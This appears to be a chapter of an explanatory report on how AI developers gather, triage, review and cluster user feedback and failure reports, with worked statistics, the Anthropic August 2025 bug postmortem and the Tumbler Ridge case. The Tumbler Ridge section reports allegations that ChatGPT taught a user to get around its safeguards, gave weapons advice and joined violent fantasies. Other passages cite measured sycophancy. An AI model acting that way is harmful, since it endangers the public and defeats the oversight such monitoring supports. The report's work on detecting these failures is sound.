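Users reveal more through what they write and do after a reply than through the dislike button. In the same 40,000 sessions, *UXBench* identified 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. Repeated requests would give a reviewer far more material than dislikes, though some would be irrelevant, since people may repeat a request because they want another version. To detect users who skim a reply and quickly move on, *UXBench* set thresholds using cases that came just before explicit dislikes. A rule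 tuned this way may mostly find more of the failures that already attract dislikes.

*Reading Between the Lines* used software to score the sentiment of the messages developers sent after each reply. This covers far more conversations than the thumbs buttons do, because nearly everyone who continues a conversation writes something. But only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive, so most of the extra coverage came from milder messages whose meaning is less certain. Software that extracts feedback from conversation also makes mistakes, and the labels Liu and colleagues obtained this way did not fully match their own.

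Silence is also hard to interpret. In the conversations behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. The interviews in *Feedback by Design* suggest that frustrated users do the same. Even users who say "thank you" may have received bad advice and not know it yet.

### When the mix of reports changes

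The people who rate conversations are not representative of all users. Anthropic thinks the ratings it receives over-represent conversations that were notably helpful or notably problematic. The mix can also change over time, which makes trends in reports hard to interpret.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues encountered this problem when they found that disempowerment potential had become more common in the rated conversations. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal difficulties. Basic errors may also have become less common, so that fewer people rated conversations because of them and conversations with disempowerment potential made up a larger share of those rated.

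In the invented example, the 40 reports of the failure make up 0.4% of all thumbs-downs. If the developer improves the assistant so that users dislike only 0.5% of ordinary conversations instead of 1%, the same 40 reports make up 0.8%. The failure would seem to have become twice as common, even though its frequency had not changed. To find out whether a failure is growing, a developer has to measure it in a sample that users did not select.

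### Complaints about correct answers, and false reports

Users also report conversations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. A tenant who learns that his landlord can legally keep his deposit might press thumbs-down because the news is bad. Others may object to a justified refusal, or may have written a request too unclear for any assistant to answer well. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether refusals or poor prompts could explain negative feedback.

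A reviewer can tell whether a complaint identifies a real failure by reading the conversation and, where necessary, checking the facts. Counting complaints doesn't reveal this, and the count may even rise when the assistant improves. Suppose a developer stops its assistant from diagnosing users' partners as narcissists. If users liked those diagnoses, thumbs-downs on relationship advice could increase even though the advice had improved.

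Some reports may be deliberately false. A political group might organise its members to report accurate answers that it dislikes, or a prankster might coax the assistant into saying something offensive and then complain. Even a few insincere users can influence a model if developers train it on votes, but if developers use reports only to find failures, an investigator has a chance to reject false reports first.

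Coordinated reports can still do harm by diverting attention. If a group adds 2,000 false thumbs-downs to the 10,000 in the invented example, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will find about 3.3 cases of the real failure instead of 4, a modest loss. But if the developer investigates whichever subject has the most reports, it will look into the 2,000 false reports before the 40 real ones.

Counting separate accounts instead of reports would limit what one person can do, though not what an organised group can. It is better to check conversations from people who filed no report, because if the assistant is failing on the subject, the failure should appear there too. The offensive reply the prankster got is a real fault in the model, but the same check would indicate whether anyone encounters it in normal use.

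### What to read alongside reports

The most important supplement to user reports is a random sample of all conversations, because it is the only source in which a failure's frequency doesn't depend on whether users complain. The sample may have to be very large. If a failure occurs in 1 in 5,000 conversations, a developer needs about 15,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Few teams could read that many, so software has to do most of the grading. Anthropic used this method to measure sycophancy and found it in 9% of conversations where people asked for guidance and 25% of those about relationships.

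However, graders look for what they are told to look for, so they may miss a failure that nobody has described yet. People should also read a smaller random sample without a checklist. They will miss most rare failures, but they may notice a common one that users have come to accept.

Two further samples can target failures that users are unlikely to report. One is highly rated conversations on personal subjects, where users may approve of bad advice. The other is conversations in which a user repeated a request several times and then left. To find factual errors, the reviewer also needs to check answers against outside sources, because the user's reaction shows only whether the answer was convincing.

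Some harm appears only later, or outside the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several sessions. A developer could also contact a random sample of people a few weeks after they asked for advice and ask whether they followed it and how it turned out. Some would not reply, so this sample would have its own gaps, but it could reach people who regretted what they had done and never went back to say so.

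## How reports are sorted and sent to human reviewers

Developers receive far more reports and flags than their staff can read, so they rely on *triage*, sorting them by urgency and kind and deciding who or what examines each. A typical pipeline collects each report with its context, links duplicates, rates its severity, classifies it, and sends it to a team, where someone reads the conversation and decides what to do. A mistake at any step can hide a failure as completely as if nobody had reported it.

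### Collecting reports and linking duplicates

Intake should turn a button press or a flag into a record that someone can investigate. A thumbs-down alone is little use to a reviewer, so the software attaches the conversation. Ideally, it also attaches details the user can't see, such as the model version and the server that handled the request.

Reviewers may still lack some context. Anthropic stores the user's custom styles and preferences with a rating, but not raw content from connectors, which let Claude read outside sources such as Google Drive. If Claude misquotes a contract in someone's Drive, the reviewer may see the wrong answer without the contract. Anthropic also keeps a rated conversation separate from the user's other chats, which protects the user but hides any problem that shows only across several conversations. OpenAI's reviewers look at a flagged account's behaviour over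 time, because a message that seems harmless alone can be worrying next to earlier ones.

The software then links records that concern the same event. One annoyed user may press thumbs-down on six replies in a row, and a faulty release may bring thousands of complaints in an hour. Linking these records saves reviewers from reading the same thing repeatedly, but the software should keep every original. Two users may report the same wrong dose of a medicine when only one of them has taken it. If the software discards that user's report as a duplicate, reviewers won't learn that the user may need help.

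It can also fail to link records that belong together. If a banned user opens a second account under another name, a reviewer may mistake a repeat offence for a first one.

### Scoring and routing

At the scoring step, software estimates what kind of problem a record contains and how serious it is. A sensible score multiplies the probability that the problem is real by the harm it would do, so a 5% chance that a user is about to attack someone ranks well above a 95% chance that the AI gave a wrong bus time. These estimates can be badly wrong. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. In triage, the same error would put an urgent case at the back of the queue.

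The kind of problem determines which team gets the case. The thirty-day answer about the boots would go to a product team, a reply that encouraged self-harm would go to the team responsible for the model's safety, and a fraudster's account would go to an abuse team. OpenAI sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. Child sexual abuse has its own reporting channel. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports made through it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

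Routing often fails when a case belongs to two teams. In the gift-card conversation that Sheahan described, an abuse team might close the user's account and the case, and nobody would ask why the assistant had dropped its own warning. Opening a separate case for each team prevents this. A new kind of problem may have no team assigned to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an early warning in 2025 that something was wrong with ChatGPT, which had begun acting as a friend and confidant. They report that OpenAI did not see the scale of the disturbing conversations.

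### Choosing a threshold

A classifier scores each conversation, and the software flags it for a human reviewer if the score is above a threshold that the developer chooses. At a given threshold, *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them a user is seriously planning violence. The developer has 20 reviewers, who each read for six hours a day and spend five minutes on each conversation, so together they can read 1,440 conversations a day. The table compares two thresholds, with invented but plausible error rates.

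| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Real threats flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Hours needed to read every flag | about 840 | about 88 |
| Real threats read in 120 hours | about 13 | 60 |

Because the harm is so rare, more than 99% of the flags at the lower threshold are false, even with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Reviewers can read only one in seven of these flags, so if they read them in order of arrival, they find about 13 of the 100 threats. At the higher threshold, they find 60. They would do slightly better still by reading the highest-scoring flags first until they ran out of time, which amounts to setting the threshold by the number of hours available.

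The higher threshold has a serious drawback, since 40 threats a day never reach a person. A developer can lessen this problem by using a low threshold for automatic responses that use few resources, such as having the assistant answer more cautiously, and a high one for human review.

Some problems are too common for any realistic number of reviewers to handle. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). Spending five minutes on one conversation from each of them would take 100,000 hours a week, which is the work of 2,500 people at 40 hours each. The assistant's own reply is therefore the main safeguard for most of these users, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct them to professional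 help.

### Why a severe report cannot wait

Developers have good reason to wait for several similar reports before they investigate a minor failure, since one bad exchange may be a fluke, but those reports can take months to arrive. Suppose a failure occurs three times a day, 2% of the people affected report it, and the developer investigates after ten reports. The tenth report will arrive after about five and a half months, and by then the failure will have happened about 500 times.

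That may be tolerable if the assistant is getting shops' opening hours wrong, but not if it is encouraging people to hurt themselves. Accumulated reports show how common a failure is, but whether the person in a particular conversation is in danger depends on what that conversation contains.

The content of a severe report should therefore be enough to send it past the ordinary queue to someone on duty who has the authority to act, whether it came from a user or a classifier. This route will produce false alarms, and people who learn which words trigger it may abuse it. But checking a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes, which is worthwhile if even one alert in a hundred is real.

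### Reading and deciding

A reviewer receives the conversation with its context and decides what to do about it. At OpenAI, the reviewer of a flagged conversation can dismiss it, give it a low priority, escalate it for closer review or find a violation that leads to a ban. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a smaller group investigates further and assesses the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal bans.

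These judgements are difficult, and reviewers disagree about them. A detailed description of a shooting may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, the AI grader and the human annotator agreed poorly even on whether an answer had resolved a complaint.

A second reviewer can help, depending on how the developer resolves disagreements. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80% of real threats and their mistakes are unrelated. The developer would catch 96% of the threats they read if it escalates a case when either reviewer is worried, but 64% if it requires both to agree. Escalating when either is worried also sends on more harmless cases, and both rules double the reading time. In practice the gain from 80% to 96% would be smaller, because whatever misled the first reviewer may mislead the second.

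Reading such material can also harm the reviewers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the outsourced workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Workers said they read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day and that the counselling did not meet their needs, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. Sama, the contractor that employed them, disputed this and said the workload was about 70 passages a shift. The workers were labelling training data for a filter rather than reviewing live reports, but the material was of the same kind. The six hours of such reading a day planned in the example may therefore be too much.

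Language models can do much of the first reading. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, among its detection tools, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues also used a model for their first screening. If a language model in the example reads all 10,090 flags from the lower threshold, keeps 95% of the real threats and dismisses 95% of the false ones, it passes about 86 real threats and 500 harmless conversations to the reviewers. They can read all of these in 49 hours, and they found only 60 threats with the higher threshold.

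The reviewers read fewer conversations, but each hour of work is more disturbing because about one in seven conversations is a real threat, up from one in eighteen. Also, if the language model misses the same indirect or coded threats as the classifier, it will keep far fewer than 95% of them.

Such mistakes are hard to find when the harm is rare. If the language model performs as assumed, the roughly 9,500 flags it dismisses include four or five real threats. Reviewers would have to read about half of the dismissed flags for a 95% chance of finding even one. Adding known examples to the queue and counting how many the model passes on would take less work, but this tests only for the kinds of threat that someone has thought to include.

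### Who may read conversations, and for how long

Anthropic says that its employees cannot read users' conversations by default. There are two exceptions. A user can share a conversation by giving feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team can read one when they need to enforce the usage policy. Giving feedback is thus what opens an ordinary conversation to the people who look for faults in the model. (Anthropic can also study usage without anyone reading individual chats, and its safety staff can investigate suspicious groups of them.)

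OpenAI permits access for more purposes. Authorised staff and outside service providers may read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix product problems, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. They must need the content for their work and take privacy training, and OpenAI logs each time someone opens it.

The companies also differ in what they publish about storage. The periods below are for consumer accounts and come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The row on training is based on the feedback policies described earlier.

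| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 5 years | No separate period given |
| Flagged conversations | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 for the classifier's scores | No separate period given |
| Ordinary chats that the user deletes | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days |
| May rated conversations be used for training? | Yes | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training |

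Both companies make exceptions to the 30-day rule, such as for legal reasons, and OpenAI also exempts chats it has already separated from the user's identity. The rules also change, and an older version of Anthropic's policy set a ten-year retention period for feedback.

If a developer stores user complaints for years, a reviewer who identifies a new failure today can look for earlier cases of it. But the developer could also use the stored complaints for training.

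### Three bugs behind one set of complaints

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

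- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went astray.
- On 25 August, a faulty setting caused occasional nonsense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
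- Also on 25 August, new code exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the first bug was so hard to notice. Suppose users report 1% of normal replies and 5% of replies from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall report rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, a change too small to distinguish from daily variation. With 16% affected, it rises to 1.64%, which would be easy to notice. If the developer had recorded which type of server produced each reported reply, it could have compared report rates by server type and seen the fivefold difference from the start.

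Anthropic had no clear way to make such connections, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so some people were affected much more than average.

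Evaluations did not reveal the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also could not always reproduce a fault by repeating the prompt. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running, so a reviewer would have been wrong to dismiss a complaint just because the same prompt worked the second time.

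Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic kept these controls and promised better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live service, and asked users to keep sending reports.

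Those reports were valuable. After Anthropic reversed the compiler-related change for Claude Haiku 3.5, staff noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and they reversed the change there too. A reward based on thumbs-downs could not have fixed these faults, because they lay in the servers and code around the model. Training on it would have penalised the model for mistakes its own behaviour had not caused.

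### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

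Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report in which anonymous sources said about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly despite the outcome. They may have seen many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. But the rule required evidence that a chat might not contain, since people who plan violence don't necessarily tell a chatbot when and where. OpenAI now accepts this, and O'Leary wrote that the company had already made its criteria more flexible, so a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

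The shooter had also got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after her name became public. It promised to improve the system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and review its detection thresholds periodically. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported.

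OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. A looser rule will catch more real threats and also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals proved justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

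In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). That same month, a journalist who had obtained some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT reported that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given her advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

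If these allegations are true, the case involved a failure of the model as well as a dangerous user. The review that O'Leary describes considered only whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. Neither decision required anyone to examine how ChatGPT had answered her. Banning an account doesn't change the answers other people get, so a flag of this kind also needs to go to the people who can correct the model.

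## How failures are grouped and new categories noticed

Developers sort reports into groups because mistakes that look unrelated can share a pattern. Reports about an outdated returns period, visa rule and bus timetable, for example, may all show the assistant standing by its answer after the user corrected it. Developers also watch for an *emerging category*, a kind of failure that has begun to appear in reports and that no existing label covers.

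### Grouping by hand

The manual method comes from qualitative research, where it is called coding. A reviewer reads each case and writes a short note on what went wrong, in her own words rather than choosing from a list. She groups similar notes, names and defines each group, and then rereads the cases to check whether the definitions fit. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) describes this movement between cases and categories as "constant comparison". It tests the categories and helps the reviewer notice what she missed the first time.

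*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) applied the method to AI agents that repair software. In a pilot round, each annotator proposed tentative categories based on the agents' logs and test results. The team refined these into a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Annotators then gave each failure one or more categories and marked the step where the decisive mistake happened. Marking the step would also help with conversations. In the conversation about the boots, the assistant first relied on an old page and later refused to reconsider, and these mistakes probably need different fixes.

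The researchers also measured how often annotators agreed on the category and on the step. Raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare. If two reviewers each apply a label to 10% of reports, they would agree on 82% of reports by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, a score of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score that low usually means the definition is vague.

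Coding by hand is too slow for the number of reports that a large assistant receives.

### Grouping by software

Software can group failures in much the same way. A language model first writes a sentence or two about what went wrong in each conversation. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to work together, the prompt for this step did not list any types of failure, so it could not steer the descriptions towards the types the researchers expected.

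A second model then turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can treat each description as a point in space and measure the distance between any two. A *cluster* is a group of conversations that an algorithm has put together because their points are close.

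The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the points into a number of clusters, k, that the developer picks in advance. It looks for the grouping that minimises

Σⱼ Σ(x in Cⱼ) ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is the j-th cluster, μⱼ is the average of its points, and ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the distance from a point to that average. As a toy example, suppose each embedding is a single number and the four reports are at 1, 2, 9 and 10. With k = 2, the grouping {1, 2} and {9, 10} has averages of 1.5 and 9.5 and a total of 1. The grouping {1} and {2, 9, 10} has a total of 38. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It can get stuck in a poor grouping, so people usually run it from several starting positions and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

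The developer can't use the total to choose k, because the total keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when every report has its own cluster. Density methods such as HDBSCAN don't need k. They group points that are close together and leave the rest ungrouped, as "noise", but the developer has to set a minimum cluster size. *GRACE* (2026), which clustered more than 30,000 descriptions of faulty reasoning steps, used a minimum of 50 and left about 14% of the descriptions as noise. With that setting, a new failure with 40 reports could never form its own cluster, so somebody should read a sample of the noise.

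Next, a language model reads some members of each cluster and proposes a name. Without constraints, it tends to choose something vague. *The Collaboration Tax* banned words such as "verify" and "communicate" from the names. *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives the model both failures from the edge of a cluster and similar cases in which nothing went wrong, so the name has to capture the difference. For the boots, a useful contrast would be a conversation in which the assistant was also out of date but accepted the correction.

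The last step is to check whether the cluster's name fits the reports in it. The simplest way is to turn the name into a question, such as "Did the assistant repeat an outdated claim after the user corrected it?", and have a person or a model answer it for every report in the cluster and some outside it. If only half of the reports in the cluster fit, either the name is wrong or the cluster mixes several failures. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, follows similar steps with ordinary conversations.

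### Grouping by topic hides failures

The clusters depend heavily on what the descriptions contain. Here are six invented reports.

| What happened | Topic | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a shop's old returns period and repeated it when corrected | Shopping | Stood by outdated information |
| Suggested leather boots to someone who wanted vegan ones | Shopping | Ignored a stated requirement |
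| Gave last year's visa rule and repeated it when corrected | Travel | Stood by outdated information |
| Planned flights for someone who had said she doesn't fly | Travel | Ignored a stated requirement |
| Gave withdrawn advice about a medicine and repeated it when corrected | Health | Stood by outdated information |
| Put peanuts in a meal plan for someone allergic to them | Health | Ignored a stated requirement |

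If the developer groups these six reports by topic, it gets a pair each for shopping, travel and health, and the two reports in each pair have nothing else in common. It would conclude that it had a few small problems in those areas. Grouping the reports by what went wrong gives two sets of three, each of which may have a single cause.

Software tends to group failures by subject rather than by type of error. Lam and colleagues explain that distances between embeddings follow surface wording more closely than human judgements of similarity, so two complaints about boots may be grouped together because they share many words. In *GRACE*, 12 of the 20 largest clusters covered only two kinds of error, split by subject. Six described mix-ups between people, things or their attributes, and six described claims that the source text did not support. The researchers had to merge them by type of error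 afterwards. In *The Collaboration Tax*, a single type of task dominated each of the 16 clusters drawn from 700 failure descriptions. That method compared word counts rather than embeddings, which probably made the problem worse.

A failure's topic can also suggest the wrong cause. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the first major error in each wrong answer that other models gave to test questions. On three demanding tests of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. The models had miscalculated, miscounted or left out something the question asked for. A developer who filed every error under "reasoning" would have tried to fix the wrong problem in those cases.

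One remedy is to leave the topic out of the description, so that the first report becomes "repeated an outdated claim after the user corrected it". *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) similarly instructs its sorting model to group failures by a reusable mechanism, not by wording, subject or the names involved. But some failures are specific to one topic. If an assistant gets only Portuguese tax law wrong, leaving out the topic removes the most useful clue. It's better to store the topic in a separate field, group by what went wrong, and then check whether any group is concentrated in one topic.

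### How well the tools work

Lam and colleagues built LLooM, which uses a language model to group texts by concept. The model condenses each text, and the software clusters the condensed versions. For each cluster, the model proposes a concept and a question for testing whether a text fits it. The model then scores every text in the collection against that question. Texts that fit no concept go through another round.

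The researchers compared LLooM with BERTopic, a widely used program that clusters embeddings and labels the clusters with keywords. On a collection of hostile posts about women, BERTopic produced "women, power, female", while LLooM produced "Dismissal of women's concerns". Across four collections, LLooM found twice as many high-quality topics on average, and its concepts covered 93% of the texts, compared with about 78% for BERTopic. In tests against lists of known concepts, LLooM's advantage was largest for subtle ones. Researchers using LLooM also noticed posts attacking the opposing political party's positions, a pattern they had overlooked in their own data. However, none of the collections consisted of failure reports, and a complaint about an assistant is often shorter and harder to interpret than a post or a paper abstract.

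TnT-LLM, which Wan and colleagues published in 2024, builds categories with a language model instead of embeddings. The model drafts a list of categories from a first batch of texts, revises it as it reads further batches, and reviews the final version for overlaps. A second stage sorts texts into the finished categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the first stage to categorise errors and checked the result with two of Wan and colleagues' tests. From about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models, they obtained 17 categories that covered 95.2% of the errors. Given an error, its assigned category and another category chosen at random, a judge model picked the assigned one 92% of the time.

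The second result is weaker than it sounds, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is usually easy to reject. A judge that can tell "Computation Error" from "Inappropriate Refusal" may not be able to tell "Incomplete Reasoning" from "Logical Reasoning Error", and reviewers tend to disagree about close pairs like that. The categories were still informative. The second most common was leaving out something the task required, a failure that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found researchers had rarely discussed.

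A harder test is whether a tool can find failures that are already known. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) took questions labelled by subject or skill and picked out the labels where a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. They then gave four methods the model's mistakes without the labels, and had another model score how well each method recovered those labels. A method that clusters embeddings scored best on maths questions (4.53) but worst on health questions (1.67). Giving GPT-4o all of the mistakes and asking what they had in common scored 4.47 on maths and 3.50 on health. Clustering may therefore be unnecessary for a few hundred reports, but it becomes useful when there are too many to fit into one prompt.

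*LOGOS* (2025), an automated version of manual coding, compared its clusters with experts' reference list of failures in systems of several AI agents and found that they matched only in part. Some failures matched neatly, but "incorrect verification" was spread over three clusters, while three different failures shared another cluster. Two failures, including the withholding of information, had no cluster. Eight clusters, including "Overconfident but incorrect assertions", matched nothing on the list. These might be noise or real failures that the experts had left out, and a person would have to read the cases to find out.

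### The precedent of Windows Error Reporting

Software companies have grouped large numbers of failure reports for decades. When a program crashes on Windows, the computer can send Microsoft a report through Windows Error Reporting. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the system's first ten years, during which it grew to cover about a billion computers and collected billions of reports.

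The system sorts reports into "buckets", aiming for each bucket to contain all the reports of a single bug. The user's computer assigns an initial bucket based on facts such as the program, its version and the place in the code where it stopped. Microsoft's servers then refine the choice with about 500 rules, which engineers had developed from experience and were adding to at about one a week. Programmers usually start with the fullest bucket, which works because a few bugs cause most crashes. In a test version of Excel, a quarter of all reports fell into 0.2% of the buckets, while the last quarter was spread over 88% of them.

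The buckets also help programmers find causes. In one bucket that seemed to implicate a part of Windows, 96% of the computers were running the same driver from an outside company, far more than the company's market share would explain. The company found the bug in its own code. Developers can compare complaints about an AI assistant by server type in the same way.

Grouping goes wrong in two opposite ways, which Microsoft's engineers call "bucket spray" and "bucket bugs". In bucket spray, reports of one bug scatter over many buckets. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) explains that this happens when the sorting rule includes something that keeps changing, such as a timestamp. A bug that occurs tens of thousands of times a day could then fill tens of thousands of buckets with one report each, none large enough to attract attention. Sorting an assistant's failures by topic scatters them in the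 same way, but less severely. In a bucket bug, reports of unrelated faults land in the same bucket. In one example, badly organised code caused every unexpected error to be blamed on the same function.

Splitting one bug across several buckets was a more common mistake than merging different bugs into one. In test versions of four Office programs, between 18% (Outlook) and 37% (PowerPoint) of reports were in a secondary bucket for their bug or alone in a bucket. Glerum and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, since some of the lone reports may have been one-off events. To look for merged bugs, they reran improved rules on stored reports of system crashes. At most 3.7% of the reports in any month moved to a different bucket, but this check misses bugs that the new rules also failed to separate.

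An AI developer will probably do worse on both counts. Unlike a crash report, which records the state of the computer, including where the program stopped, a complaint records only what the user noticed. Microsoft found that programmers were about five times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one described by a person. Language models can also group together failures that are different. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a version of BERTopic with model-written labels put a robot's missing steps, wrong steps and steps in the wrong order into the same broad "planning" groups.

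The size of a group is also weaker evidence of how common a failure is for AI assistants than for software crashes. Glerum and colleagues estimated that Windows Vista users submitted 70% to 80% of their error reports, so a large group of reports was good evidence of a common bug. Users of assistants report far less, and more selectively. Automatic counts can also mislead, as when a single infected computer sent 27,000 reports. Counting users rather than reports in each group avoids this problem.

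### Noticing that a group is growing

People who monitor drug safety have to spot a new side effect among reports of many known ones. A common tool is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. To apply it to an assistant, a developer compares the share of reports that concern a particular failure on a new model with the same share on the old model:

PRR = (A / (A + B)) / (C / (C + D))

A is the number of reports of the failure on the new model, and B is the number of other reports on that model. C and D are the same counts for the old model. Suppose 60 of 4,000 reports on the new model are about it standing by outdated information, compared with 30 of 6,000 on the old one. The shares are 1.5% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 3.

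Chance alone could produce a ratio of 3 if the numbers were small. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, gives a formula for the uncertainty:

s = √(1/A + 1/C − 1/(A + B) − 1/(C + D))

The 95% confidence interval runs from the PRR divided by e^(1.96s) to the PRR multiplied by e^(1.96s). In the example, s is about 0.22 and the interval is 1.9 to 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many reports (6 of 400 against 3 of 600), the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would be 0.8 to 12, and the developer could not tell whether anything had changed.

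Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the method on 15 new drugs in Britain. They defined a signal as at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug made no difference. In the example with 60 reports it is about 27.) They found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed investigation. A developer can likewise expect most signals to concern problems it has already recorded. Even so, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, a test by the agency found that statistical screening could have detected important safety problems earlier than routine methods in about 54% of cases.

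### Why a higher ratio may not mean more failures

The PRR compares shares of reports, which can change even when the failure's rate does not. Suppose the 6,000 reports on the old model came from 1 million conversations, and the 4,000 on the new model came from 2 million. Users would then have reported the failure 30 times per million conversations on both models. The PRR is 3 only because users complained less about everything else on the new model.

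A surge in other complaints can also hide a failure. If a technical fault brings in 4,000 extra complaints about slow replies on the new model, the 60 reports become 0.75% of the total and the PRR drops to 1.5, below the usual threshold. Drug researchers call this masking. A developer can reduce it by leaving the slow-reply complaints out of the calculation.

Drug regulators often rely on shares of reports because they don't know how many people have taken a drug. For this reason, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against using such data to estimate how common a side effect is. AI developers do know how many conversations each model has had, so they can calculate reports per million conversations alongside the PRR and look into any disagreement between the two. But both figures include only the failures that users report.

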